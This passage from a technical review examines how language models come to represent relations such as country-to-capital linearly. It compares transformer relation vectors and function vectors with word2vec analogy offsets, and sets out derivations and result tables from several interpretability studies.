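But the condition is harder to meet in a transformer, because the context can be a whole text that makes a particular country's capital the likely next word. After "The capital of Poland is", the odds of "Warsaw" over "Poland" are very high, but there is no reason to expect the odds of "Beijing" over "China" to be equally high.

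Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They too describe each token by a list of two-valued concepts. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female. They first consider only texts that leave a concept open. If the odds for that concept are the same in all of these texts, whatever the values of the other concepts, its offsets are parallel in the part of the space that the texts' states occupy. The odds meet this condition when the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues consider that too much to expect of real language.

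Their main result concerns texts that do settle the concept. If a text makes clear that the ruler is female, the probability of "king" relative to "queen" should be close to zero. An exponential never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the inner product between the offset *δ* and the state. If *h*₁ is the state for texts that require the female word and *h*₀ the state for texts that require the male one, the loss is

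exp(−*δ* · *h*₁) + exp(*δ* · *h*₀).

Many vectors *δ* can make this loss as small as we like, but gradient descent favours one direction. Earlier work on classification showed that gradient descent converges to the direction that separates the two states by the widest margin. That direction depends on *h*₁ and *h*₀, not on the word pair, so queen − king and woman − man become parallel even if their log-odds never matched.

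If training also updates the states, and all the vectors start out equally long and at right angles to each other, the difference *h*₁ − *h*₀ becomes parallel to the offsets too. Gradient descent may therefore make a relation vector resemble an unembedding offset by pushing the angle between them towards zero, even though the model's predictions don't determine the angle between an offset and a change of state.

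The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, in which each text determines only one concept. Jiang and colleagues tested the wider claim on simulated data with three to seven concepts. The average cosine was at least 0.97 in every case, both between output offsets for the same concept and between output offsets and differences of state.

To test a real model, they took 150 random samples from translated books for each of four language pairs and ran both language versions of each through Llama-2-7B. They averaged the differences between the final states and compared them with unembedding offsets for 27 concepts. The French-to-Spanish difference matched offsets for similar language pairs better than it matched unrelated offsets. But the cosines were much lower than in the simulations, and the experiment didn't test the states from which a model predicts a capital city. The result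 is therefore modest evidence that training aligns the two kinds of vector in a full-sized model.

More recent theory suggests why the alignment should be imperfect. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training of a small linear network exactly for two concepts, shape and colour. They asked how parallel the change from circle to square is for red and blue objects. The answer depends on a ratio *ν*, which compares how much the data vary with the combination of shape and colour to how much they vary with shape alone. With *ν*ₓ for the inputs and *ν*ᵧ for the targets, the cosine at the end of training is

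(1 − √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ)) / (1 + √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ)).

If both ratios are 0.25, the cosine is 0.6. The cosine reaches 1 only if one of the ratios is zero. The special political use of "Beijing" is this kind of combined effect, because it belongs neither to capitals in general nor to everything Chinese. The network in the proof is linear and minimises squared error, so the formula doesn't apply directly to a language model. But Yang and colleagues also trained a deep image network, in which the cosine rose and fell during training before levelling off well below 1. This looks more like the weakly parallel offsets in real embeddings than the perfect alignment in the proof by Jiang and colleagues.

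### How often do the country and capital appear together?

If both kinds of vector come from the same statistics, relations should become more regular in transformers as the relevant words become more common in the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a family of open models with public training data. They measured how well a linear relational embedding, a matrix plus a constant, describes each of 24 factual relations. They didn't transfer vectors, as the GPT-2 Medium experiments also led by Merullo did.

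For OLMo, they searched about 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 subjects and answers and counted how often each pair appeared in the same training sequence. They did this for eight stages of training. They measured linearity by how often edits like those of Hernandez and colleagues changed the model's answer as intended.

The average number of co-occurrences for a relation correlated with the success of the edits at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the answers alone. Above a certain number of co-occurrences, edits succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on average.

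| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The threshold didn't depend on the stage of training. Relations that passed it within the first 41 billion tokens were usually already close to linear. The smaller model seems to need more examples, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

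A model can know facts about a relation without representing that relation linearly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, but edits that test for linearity succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average in the training text. The model must have another way of recalling these facts, perhaps one closer to a lookup table.

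The link with frequency is strong enough that the linearity of a relation can be used to estimate how common an answer is. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo to do this. When they applied it to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true frequency for 65 per cent of answers, compared with 42 per cent for a regression that used the model's probabilities and accuracy.

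Their result resembles earlier findings that static embeddings form regular offsets only when the words are frequent enough. But it fits poorly with the experiment that removed co-occurring pairs, where static analogies survived even though a relation's words never appeared together. In transformers, the number of times the words appear together is the best of the three predictors.

One explanation is that the co-occurrence count is a proxy for other properties of the words. Countries that often appear with their capitals are also frequent in general, and the two words probably share many other neighbours. How common the answer is doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation by itself. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.11) between how readily the model produces an answer token after generic openings and how well the linear approximation works.

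The other explanation is that the transformer learns the relation from sentences that state it. In that case, the two kinds of vector depend on different parts of the text. An analogy test needs only a vector for "Warsaw" that resembles the one for "Poland", whereas a transformer has to answer a question about the capital. One could distinguish the explanations by training a transformer on text in which no passage mentions both a country and its capital. If relation vectors still formed, their origin would be much closer to that of analogy offsets.

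### Learning to add the vector

If unembedding offsets are parallel, one added vector can work for many countries, but a network doesn't necessarily add that vector. A transformer with no layers could have parallel unembedding offsets if the statistics of neighbouring words were regular enough, yet it would have no feedforward layer to add the vector.

The theory by Bu and colleagues comes closest to filling this gap. They prove that a transformer trained by gradient descent can learn to retrieve a vector for a task and add it to the vector for a word. Their transformer has one layer. Attention gathers information from the prompt, a normalisation step scales the result to length 1, and the residual connection adds the vector for the last word:

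*h* = (attention output) / ‖attention output‖ + *x*.

The network names a capital correctly only if its attention output points along the task vector for capitals. Whether it learns to do this depends on the training data. Bu and colleagues compare question-and-answer sentences, in which one token carries the task vector, with bare lists such as "Japan Tokyo France Paris China". A network trained on the sentences learns to extract the task vector, and its error becomes arbitrarily small on both kinds of prompt. It can also apply the vector to words with new features. A network trained on the lists instead memorises features of particular words and never isolates the task vector.

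The proof assumes parallel offsets, so it shows that a network can learn to use them but doesn't explain where they come from. In the proof, attention retrieves the vector without a separate nonlinear feedforward step, whereas in GPT-2 Medium a feedforward layer switches "Poland" to "Warsaw". Bu and colleagues say they are explaining some recall tasks with one-token answers, not how language models recall facts in general.

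A single step of gradient descent suggests why a late feedforward layer might learn to write something like an offset. Ignoring normalisation and any later layers, the change to the state *h* that most quickly raises the log-probability of "Warsaw" is

*u*(Warsaw) − Σ p(*t*) *u*(*t*),

where the sum runs over all tokens *t*. If the state gives nearly all of the probability to "Poland", this is approximately *u*(Warsaw) − *u*(Poland), the unembedding offset. The layer's output is a sum of value vectors *v*ᵢ with coefficients *m*ᵢ, so training moves each *v*ᵢ in this direction by an amount proportional to *m*ᵢ.

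The same gradient can produce either a shared offset or a lookup-table entry, depending on which questions give a value vector a large coefficient. If the coefficient is large for every question about a capital, training pushes the vector towards every country's offset. The parts that differ between countries largely cancel, leaving something close to the average offset. If the coefficient is large only for Poland, training pushes the vector towards Warsaw − Poland alone, and it becomes an entry in a lookup table.

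Which one develops depends on whether the layer has coefficients that respond to a request for a capital regardless of the country. The co-occurrence theories don't cover this, because they describe the vectors a model assigns to words, not when a layer becomes active. The argument also assumes that the state already predicts "Poland" when it reaches the layer. Early in training it may not, and the push then points from the model's actual prediction towards "Warsaw".

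## Does the comparison with word embeddings clarify or mislead?

The comparison with word2vec is useful for understanding what happens when a late layer adds a relation vector to a state, but not for understanding where that vector comes from. It also does not describe function vectors well. These are a second kind of vector that makes a transformer apply a relation. Attention heads produce them earlier in the model, and their effects differ from those of a fixed difference between two word embeddings.

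### Two correct predictions

Anyone familiar with word2vec would expect a relation vector to work for new arguments, and in the transfer test it sometimes did. They would also expect subtracting the vector to reverse the relation. Adding Warsaw − Poland moves "China" towards "Beijing", so subtracting it should move "Beijing" towards "China".

Merullo and colleagues found such a reversal in GPT-2 Medium. Adding their uppercasing vector turns "brown" into "Brown", and subtracting it makes words lower-case. This follows from the formula for logits, because adding *r* to the final state changes the logit of "Brown" relative to that of "brown" by (*u*(Brown) − *u*(brown)) · *r*, and subtracting *r* changes it by the same amount in the other direction. If the vector only stored the answer "Brown", subtracting it would lower that word's score without making other colours lower-case.

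The accuracy figures only partly support the reversal. On questions where the model could copy a lower-case answer from the prompt, adding the vector lowered accuracy more than subtracting it did, as expected. But subtracting it also lowered accuracy, possibly because the model doesn't need its late feedforward layers for copying and any vector inserted there interferes.

For capitals, the equivalent test would be to subtract the saved vector from a state that predicts "Beijing" and look for "China". This might work better than the original test, since Linzen found that static offsets recover countries from capitals far more reliably than the reverse.

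### What people do by hand in word2vec

In word2vec analogies, a person chooses the example pair, subtracts one word's vector from the other's, and chooses the word to add the offset to. A transformer has to infer both the relation and what it applies to from the prompt, and no part of it subtracts one word's vector from another's.

The feedforward layer can write a vector that leads to capitals only if the state it receives already indicates that the prompt asks for a capital. A question about Poland's currency needs a different vector, even though the country is the same. The layer is nonlinear, so its output for a question about Poland's capital need not be the sum of one part for "Poland" and another for "capital".

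The argument must also reach the position where the model makes its prediction. Merullo and colleagues suggest how training might lead to this. If the right answer is "Brown" and the prompt contains "brown", copying "brown" to the end of the prompt is a useful first step, and attention heads that copy words are common in transformers. Later layers can then learn to change the copied word into the answer.

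The transfer test skipped both of these steps, because the prompt already supplied "China" and the saved vector came from a question about a capital. It tested only the last step, which is the one most like word2vec.

Bu and colleagues include finding the relation in their theory, and they count this step as an advantage of transformers over static embeddings. In their model, a word like "China" belongs to several relations. If the examples in the prompt pair countries with national symbols, the answer for China is "panda", and if they pair countries with national flowers, it is "peony". The network has to find the concept that the examples share and retrieve the corresponding vector before it can add anything. With word2vec, a person has already chosen the relation by picking the example pair.

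### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of a transformer that recognises which task a prompt demonstrates. They gave the model ten worked examples, such as pairs of opposites, followed by a new word. They then built a function vector from the outputs of a few attention heads:

1. Run the model on 100 such prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token.
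2. Run the model on prompts whose answers have been shuffled, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from the proper prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Do this for every head and for many tasks.
4. Choose the heads that raise it most, and add up their average outputs for the task.

The researchers used the same ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads for every task, but the heads' average outputs differ from task to task. Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to a single word, whereas the vector in the transfer test came from one question about Poland.

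To test a function vector, the researchers added it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the model. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only questions that each model answers correctly when given ten examples.

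The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector added, GPT-J completes 'The word "limitless", means' with "finite". With the capitals vector added, it completes "When you think of", followed by a country, with the capital 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent without the vector. The vectors that Merullo and colleagues took from GPT-J's feedforward layers had only a slight effect on capitals. The two tests used different prompts, but in GPT-J an early vector from attention seems to work much better than a late one from a feedforward layer for making the model name a capital.

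Todd and colleagues give three arguments that function vectors aren't word offsets: they can produce opposites, they lose much of their effect when rebuilt from the words they decode to, and they stop working in late layers.

### Can adding a constant produce opposites?

The same exact offset can't turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", because adding it twice would have to change nothing, which is only true of a zero offset. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector that produces antonyms must work some other way.

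As it stands, this argument covers only exact offsets. But it also holds for approximate offsets under two conditions: the model has tied embeddings, and the state is the word's own vector. Write *x* and *x′* for the vectors of two opposites. For an added vector *r* to work in both directions, each word must outscore the other when the other is the argument:

*x′* · (*x* + *r*) > *x* · (*x* + *r*) and *x* · (*x′* + *r*) > *x′* · (*x′* + *r*).

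Adding the two inequalities cancels every term that contains *r*. What remains is 2*x* · *x′* > ‖*x*‖² + ‖*x′*‖², which is the same as

−‖*x* − *x′*‖² > 0.

This would require the squared distance between the two words' vectors to be negative, which is impossible, so no constant offset works in both directions.

The proof assumes that the input word can be returned as the answer. The usual word2vec test excludes it, so when the input is "big", "small" only has to score higher than the remaining words. Even a zero offset could then give the right answer in both directions, if "big" and "small" are each other's nearest neighbours. That is plausible for many opposites, because people use them in similar sentences.

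The proof also breaks down if the state isn't the word's own vector. Let *h*(*x*) be the state for a word and *u*(*x*) its unembedding vector. The same steps now lead to the condition

(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*x′*)) · (*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x′*)) < 0.

For a constant vector *r* to swap "big" and "small", "big" must have a smaller lead over "small" in the state for "big" than in the state for "small". A network can meet this condition if its layers process the state before the readout, so that the layers do the swapping while *r* stays constant. This applies to GPT-2 despite its tied embeddings, because its states have been through many layers. A function vector that produces antonyms is therefore evidence that the model does more than add an offset to a word's own vector. It doesn't show that the added vector can't be constant, since each task's function vector is a constant.

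Cycles of three or more words strengthen the argument. Todd and colleagues made one function vector for "next item" and another for "previous item". With the first, GPT-J answers "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". With the second, it answers "Saturday" for "Sunday".

An offset between static vectors can't do this for the days of the week, even if the search excludes the current day. For each day, the next day would have to outscore the previous one:

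*x*(next) · (*x*(today) + *r*) > *x*(previous) · (*x*(today) + *r*).

When the seven inequalities are added, each side contains the inner product of every pair of neighbouring days once, plus the inner product of *r* with the sum of all seven days. The two sides are equal, so the left can't be greater than the right. Closeness is symmetric, so it can't distinguish the next day from the previous one, and adding the same *r* to every day can't do so for all seven. As with opposites, the proof doesn't apply to a transformer, because its states differ from its word vectors.

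A simplified transformer shows how adding a vector can lead to something other than vector addition. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, study task vectors, close relatives of function vectors that consist of the whole hidden state at the end of a prompt with examples. They argue that inserting a task vector into a new prompt works like giving the model one worked example, blended from the original ones. If that example pairs *x*₁ with *y*₁, a linear attention layer predicts something proportional to

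(*x*₁ · *x*) *y*₁

for a new word *x*. The inserted vector multiplies the word instead of being added to it. If *y*₁ is −*x*₁, the layer turns *x*₁ into −*x*₁ and −*x*₁ into *x*₁, so it can swap two opposites whose vectors are exact negatives.

But the prediction is always a multiple of *y*₁, so one such vector can't handle two-way tasks in general. Dong and colleagues confirmed that task vectors fail on such tasks in Llama-7B. The simplified layer is also too limited to explain Todd and colleagues' antonym vector, which works for about half of a wide range of words. The model probably uses associations between opposites learned in training.

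### Can the top words rebuild the vector?

For some tasks, decoding a function vector gives words that look like typical answers. The vector for capitals decodes to Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and the one for past tenses to "received", "changed" and "killed". One would expect this of a vector that pushes the output towards a category. But the antonym vector decodes to words like "lesser", "wrong" and "negate", which have more to do with the idea of opposites than with any particular answer, and the vector for translating English into French decodes to nonsense.

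To test whether these words are enough, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decode to almost the same probabilities. One version matched only the 100 most likely tokens, and the other matched all of the about 50,000 tokens. They then used the new vectors in place of the originals.

| Task | Original function vector | Matching the top 100 tokens | Matching all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
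| Word to capitalised word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Word to opposite | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Capitals come closest to the word2vec picture, because a vector that favours the same top 100 tokens as the original vector keeps more than two thirds of the original's accuracy. For antonyms and French, matching the top 100 tokens recovers almost none of the effect, but matching all tokens recovers most of it. Oddly, the capitals vector did worse when it matched more tokens. Its accuracy varied by 15 to 19 percentage points between runs, so the fitting procedure may explain some of the difference.

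These results show that a function vector contains more than its top words, but a real offset might fail the same test. The offset Warsaw − Poland raises the scores of capitals and lowers those of countries, but a list of the 100 most likely tokens leaves out the countries. Decoding also rescales a vector, so two vectors of very different lengths can decode to the same probabilities but have different effects in the middle of the model. Rebuilding a real offset in the same way would show how much accuracy to expect.

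Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. The researchers added the capitals vector to GPT-J's residual stream and measured which tokens' log-probabilities rose the most. The table shows the five largest increases for two countries, with two of the vector's own top words for comparison. Some tokens are only the first part of a name.

| Country | Largest increases | Moscow | London |
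|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Pret(oria) 4.7, Johannes(burg) 4.2, Dur(ban) 4.0, Cape (Town) 3.9, Kimber(ley) 3.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Syria | Damascus 4.9, Tart(us) 4.2, Raqqa 4.1, Dam 4.0, Aleppo 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

For South Africa, adding the vector raised Pretoria's score by at least 1.0 more than that of Damascus, which wasn't among the five largest increases. For Syria, it raised Damascus's score by at least 1.1 more than Pretoria's. A constant added just before the readout couldn't produce both results because, leaving normalisation aside, it would change Pretoria's score relative to Damascus's by the same amount for every country. The later layers must therefore combine the vector with the country.

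The increases also include many cities that aren't capitals, such as Durban and Aleppo. For these two countries, the vector seems to promote the country's cities in general, with a capital ranked first.

### Early and late layers

The third argument is that function vectors work best in early and middle layers, and their effect falls to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 80 layers, the drop comes after layer 48. If a function vector were an offset between output words, it should work just as well near the end, where fewer layers could interfere with it. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers a nonlinear computation in the middle layers, and that adding it later leaves too few layers to carry out that computation.

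Some kinds of offset could still exist despite the drop. Hidden states may represent the same words in different directions at different depths, so an offset between states at layer 9 could fail at layer 25 because it no longer points the right way. But the argument rules out an offset that acts directly on the output scores, as a late relation vector would.

Todd and colleagues make the same distinction. They judge that the feedforward vectors found by Merullo and colleagues, which work in late layers and have little or no effect in early ones, "more closely resemble semantic vector offsets" than their own function vectors do. Their evidence therefore counts against treating every vector that applies a relation as a word offset, but not against the comparison that Merullo and colleagues made.

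Function vectors and relation vectors could be parts of the same computation. In the models that Merullo and colleagues studied, the answer replaces the argument about two thirds of the way through the layers, roughly where function vectors stop working in Todd and colleagues' models. A function vector may specify which relation the later layers should apply, and those layers may then write a relation vector. To test this, one could add the capitals function vector to a prompt that only repeats "China" and check whether the late feedforward layers write the same vector as they do for a real question about capitals. If they do, the comparison with word2vec would describe the end of the process, and the function vector would select the relation, as a person does in word2vec by choosing an example pair.

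### Vectors that work but decode to nonsense

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested the link between a vector's effect and its decoded words on newer models. The study covers 12 tasks and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Unlike Todd and colleagues, Nadaf built the vectors by subtracting the average state for prompts without examples from the average state for prompts with 15 examples. Each task had eight phrasings, and the reported accuracy is for the layer and strength at which the vector worked best.

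The vectors often worked well, with accuracy of 82 to 98 per cent for past tenses and 85 to 100 per cent for plurals. But even vectors with an accuracy above 90 per cent decoded to fragments like "deo" and "aday". On average, at most 3.5 per cent of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. Nadaf concludes that the vectors contain instructions for a computation, not the direction of an answer.

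Nadaf also tested whether early decoding could find the right answer in the states of the unaltered model. In 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked and early decoding found the answer at some layer, with 10 per cent accuracy as the threshold for both. In ten combinations only the vector worked, and in three only decoding did. The most striking gap was for capitals in the base Llama model, where the vector reached 88.0 per cent accuracy at layer 4, but the right answer was among the top ten decoded tokens at most 5.6 per cent of the time.

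Nadaf tested in two ways whether a better decoder would close the gaps. The first was a restricted version of the tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each coordinate of the state before decoding. In this analysis, 13 of the 14 gaps remained. The second was a small neural network trained to predict the answer from the state. To make sure it wasn't just learning which answers are common, Nadaf trained another network on shuffled answers and required the first to do clearly better. This test closed five of the ten gaps, including the one for capitals in Llama. The comparison with shuffled answers also prevented a false result for the colours of objects, where both networks did equally well because there are so few colours to guess.

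Some of the gaps may result from the scoring. Nadaf counted the vector as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the decoding score considered only the very next token. At the last layer, early decoding gives the model's own prediction, so the right capital should appear there if the vector made Llama predict it as the next token. But with the vector added, the capital was among the ten most likely next tokens at most 7.8 per cent of the time at any layer. The altered model may often write something else first, or begin the answer with a different token from the one Nadaf looked for. The measure can detect the effect in some models, since the vector for colours raised the decoding score from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent in the instruction-tuned Mistral model.

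The scoring doesn't affect the nonsense words that the vectors decode to, but these have a simpler explanation than hidden instructions. Many of the vectors work best in early layers, where early decoding often gives nonsense for any state. The restricted tuned lens raised the share of correct answers among the decoded tokens only from 1.8 to 2.3 per cent, but it can't correct for a rotation between an early layer and the output. The nonsense words are therefore good evidence that these vectors aren't offsets between output words, but weaker evidence that they aren't offsets between early hidden states.

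How well a vector decodes also depends on how researchers make it. In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) started with function vectors like those of Todd and colleagues and trained them on about 20 word pairs per relation, without changing the model. The trained vectors completed word pairs more accurately, and relation words were easier to decode from them, so a vector that works well can also decode to meaningful words.

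Nadaf compared eight vectors for each task, one for each phrasing, and found that the cosine between two of them barely predicted how well one would work on the other's phrasing. After accounting for the task, the cosine explained at most an additional 1.1 per cent of the variation in accuracy. In each model, thousands of tests had a cosine above 0.8 but an accuracy below 40 per cent. A high cosine between a relation vector and an analogy offset would therefore be weak evidence that they do the same thing, and swapping one for the other would be a much better test.

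### Adding tasks instead of words

Function vectors have an arithmetic of their own. Todd and colleagues gave models a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and four possible tasks: copy the first item, copy the last item, name the capital of the first, or name the capital of the last. They then tried to make the vector for the last of these from the other three:

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy.

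First-Capital − First-Copy + Last-Copy has the same form as King − Man + Woman, but each term stands for a task. Subtracting First-Copy from First-Capital should leave the step from a country to its capital, and adding Last-Copy should apply that step to the last item, France. The researchers tested the sum by adding it to the model and reading the model's answer, much as Tenenbaum and McCoy do with whole networks.

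With the sum, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60 per cent of the time. It did so 15 per cent of the time with the function vector taken directly from examples of the task, and 32 per cent of the time with ten examples and no vector. The table compares the direct vector with the sum for four tasks on the last item of a list, counting all questions.

| Task on the last item | GPT-J, direct vector and sum | Llama 2 13B, direct vector and sum | Llama 2 70B, direct vector and sum |
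|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 15%, 60% | 73%, 37% | 91%, 94% |
| Product to company | 30%, 41% | 44%, 60% | 34%, 34% |
| Word to opposite | 2%, 7% | 26%, 17% | 43%, 47% |
| English to French | 16%, 6% | 32%, 12% | 13%, 17% |

The result for capitals in GPT-J doesn't hold in general. The sum did only half as well as the direct vector in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the two did about equally well in the largest model. Todd and colleagues suggest that sums work when the two parts of a task, choosing a word from the list and transforming it, rely on separate mechanisms. Much of the sum's advantage in GPT-J may also come from the weakness of the direct vector, since the model doesn't do the task well even with ten examples.

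The antonym row shows most clearly how this differs from adding word vectors. In the largest model, the sum produced the opposite of the last word 47 per cent of the time, even though no single offset between tied static vectors could turn each word in a pair of opposites into the other. The addition combines instructions that the rest of the model then carries out.

Kang and colleagues use sums of function vectors to solve four-word analogies, the problem that made word2vec famous. For "nose is to scent as antenna is to what?", they first measure how well each of 118 known relation vectors helps the model get from "nose" to "scent". After a further trained adjustment, they use these measurements as weights in a sum of the 118 vectors. This sum represents the relation, and they add it to the model as it processes "antenna".

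The researchers report much better results on two sets of hard analogies, one of them from the American SAT exam. Without the vectors, Llama 3.1 had the right answer among its first five for 52.7 per cent of the SAT questions. Like word2vec, the method takes a relation from one pair of words and applies it to another. But it never subtracts the vector for "nose" from the vector for "scent", and it relies on relations that the researchers have already extracted from the model.

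Word arithmetic and function vectors can exist in the same model, since Feucht and colleagues tested offsets in Llama 2 with word pairs taken partly from Todd and colleagues' tasks. Feucht and colleagues suggest that these offsets may be the same as the feedforward relation vectors, but that suggestion doesn't extend to function vectors, which must also produce opposites.

### A separate claim about human analogies

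The parallelogram is also a theory of how people think, and evidence for that theory is easy to mistake for evidence about transformers. In 1973 David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that people solve analogies by completing a parallelogram in a mental space of concepts. A 2020 study by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths cast doubt on this. For questions of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", the simpler rule of choosing a word similar to C predicted the full range of people's answers better than the parallelogram did.

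In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) compared answers from people and six language models to the same 846 problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", and had people rate them. Raters gave higher scores to answers whose offset from C in GloVe was more nearly parallel to the offset from A to B. They preferred the models' answers on average, mainly because people had given more weak ones. The answers' similarity to C didn't explain this preference, which disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers. They conclude that the parallelogram describes what makes an analogy good, but may not fully describe how people or models come up with one.

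Despite its title, the study found little sign of parallelograms inside the models. For four of the six models, the researchers measured how parallel the offsets between the words' hidden states were. This measure predicted people's ratings much less well than GloVe did, with a standardised coefficient of at most 0.094, compared with 0.193. A model can therefore give answers that fit a parallelogram in GloVe without having a similar one in its own states. The researchers examined only the hidden states for the words, so the study doesn't test whether a feedforward layer adds a constant vector when the model answers.
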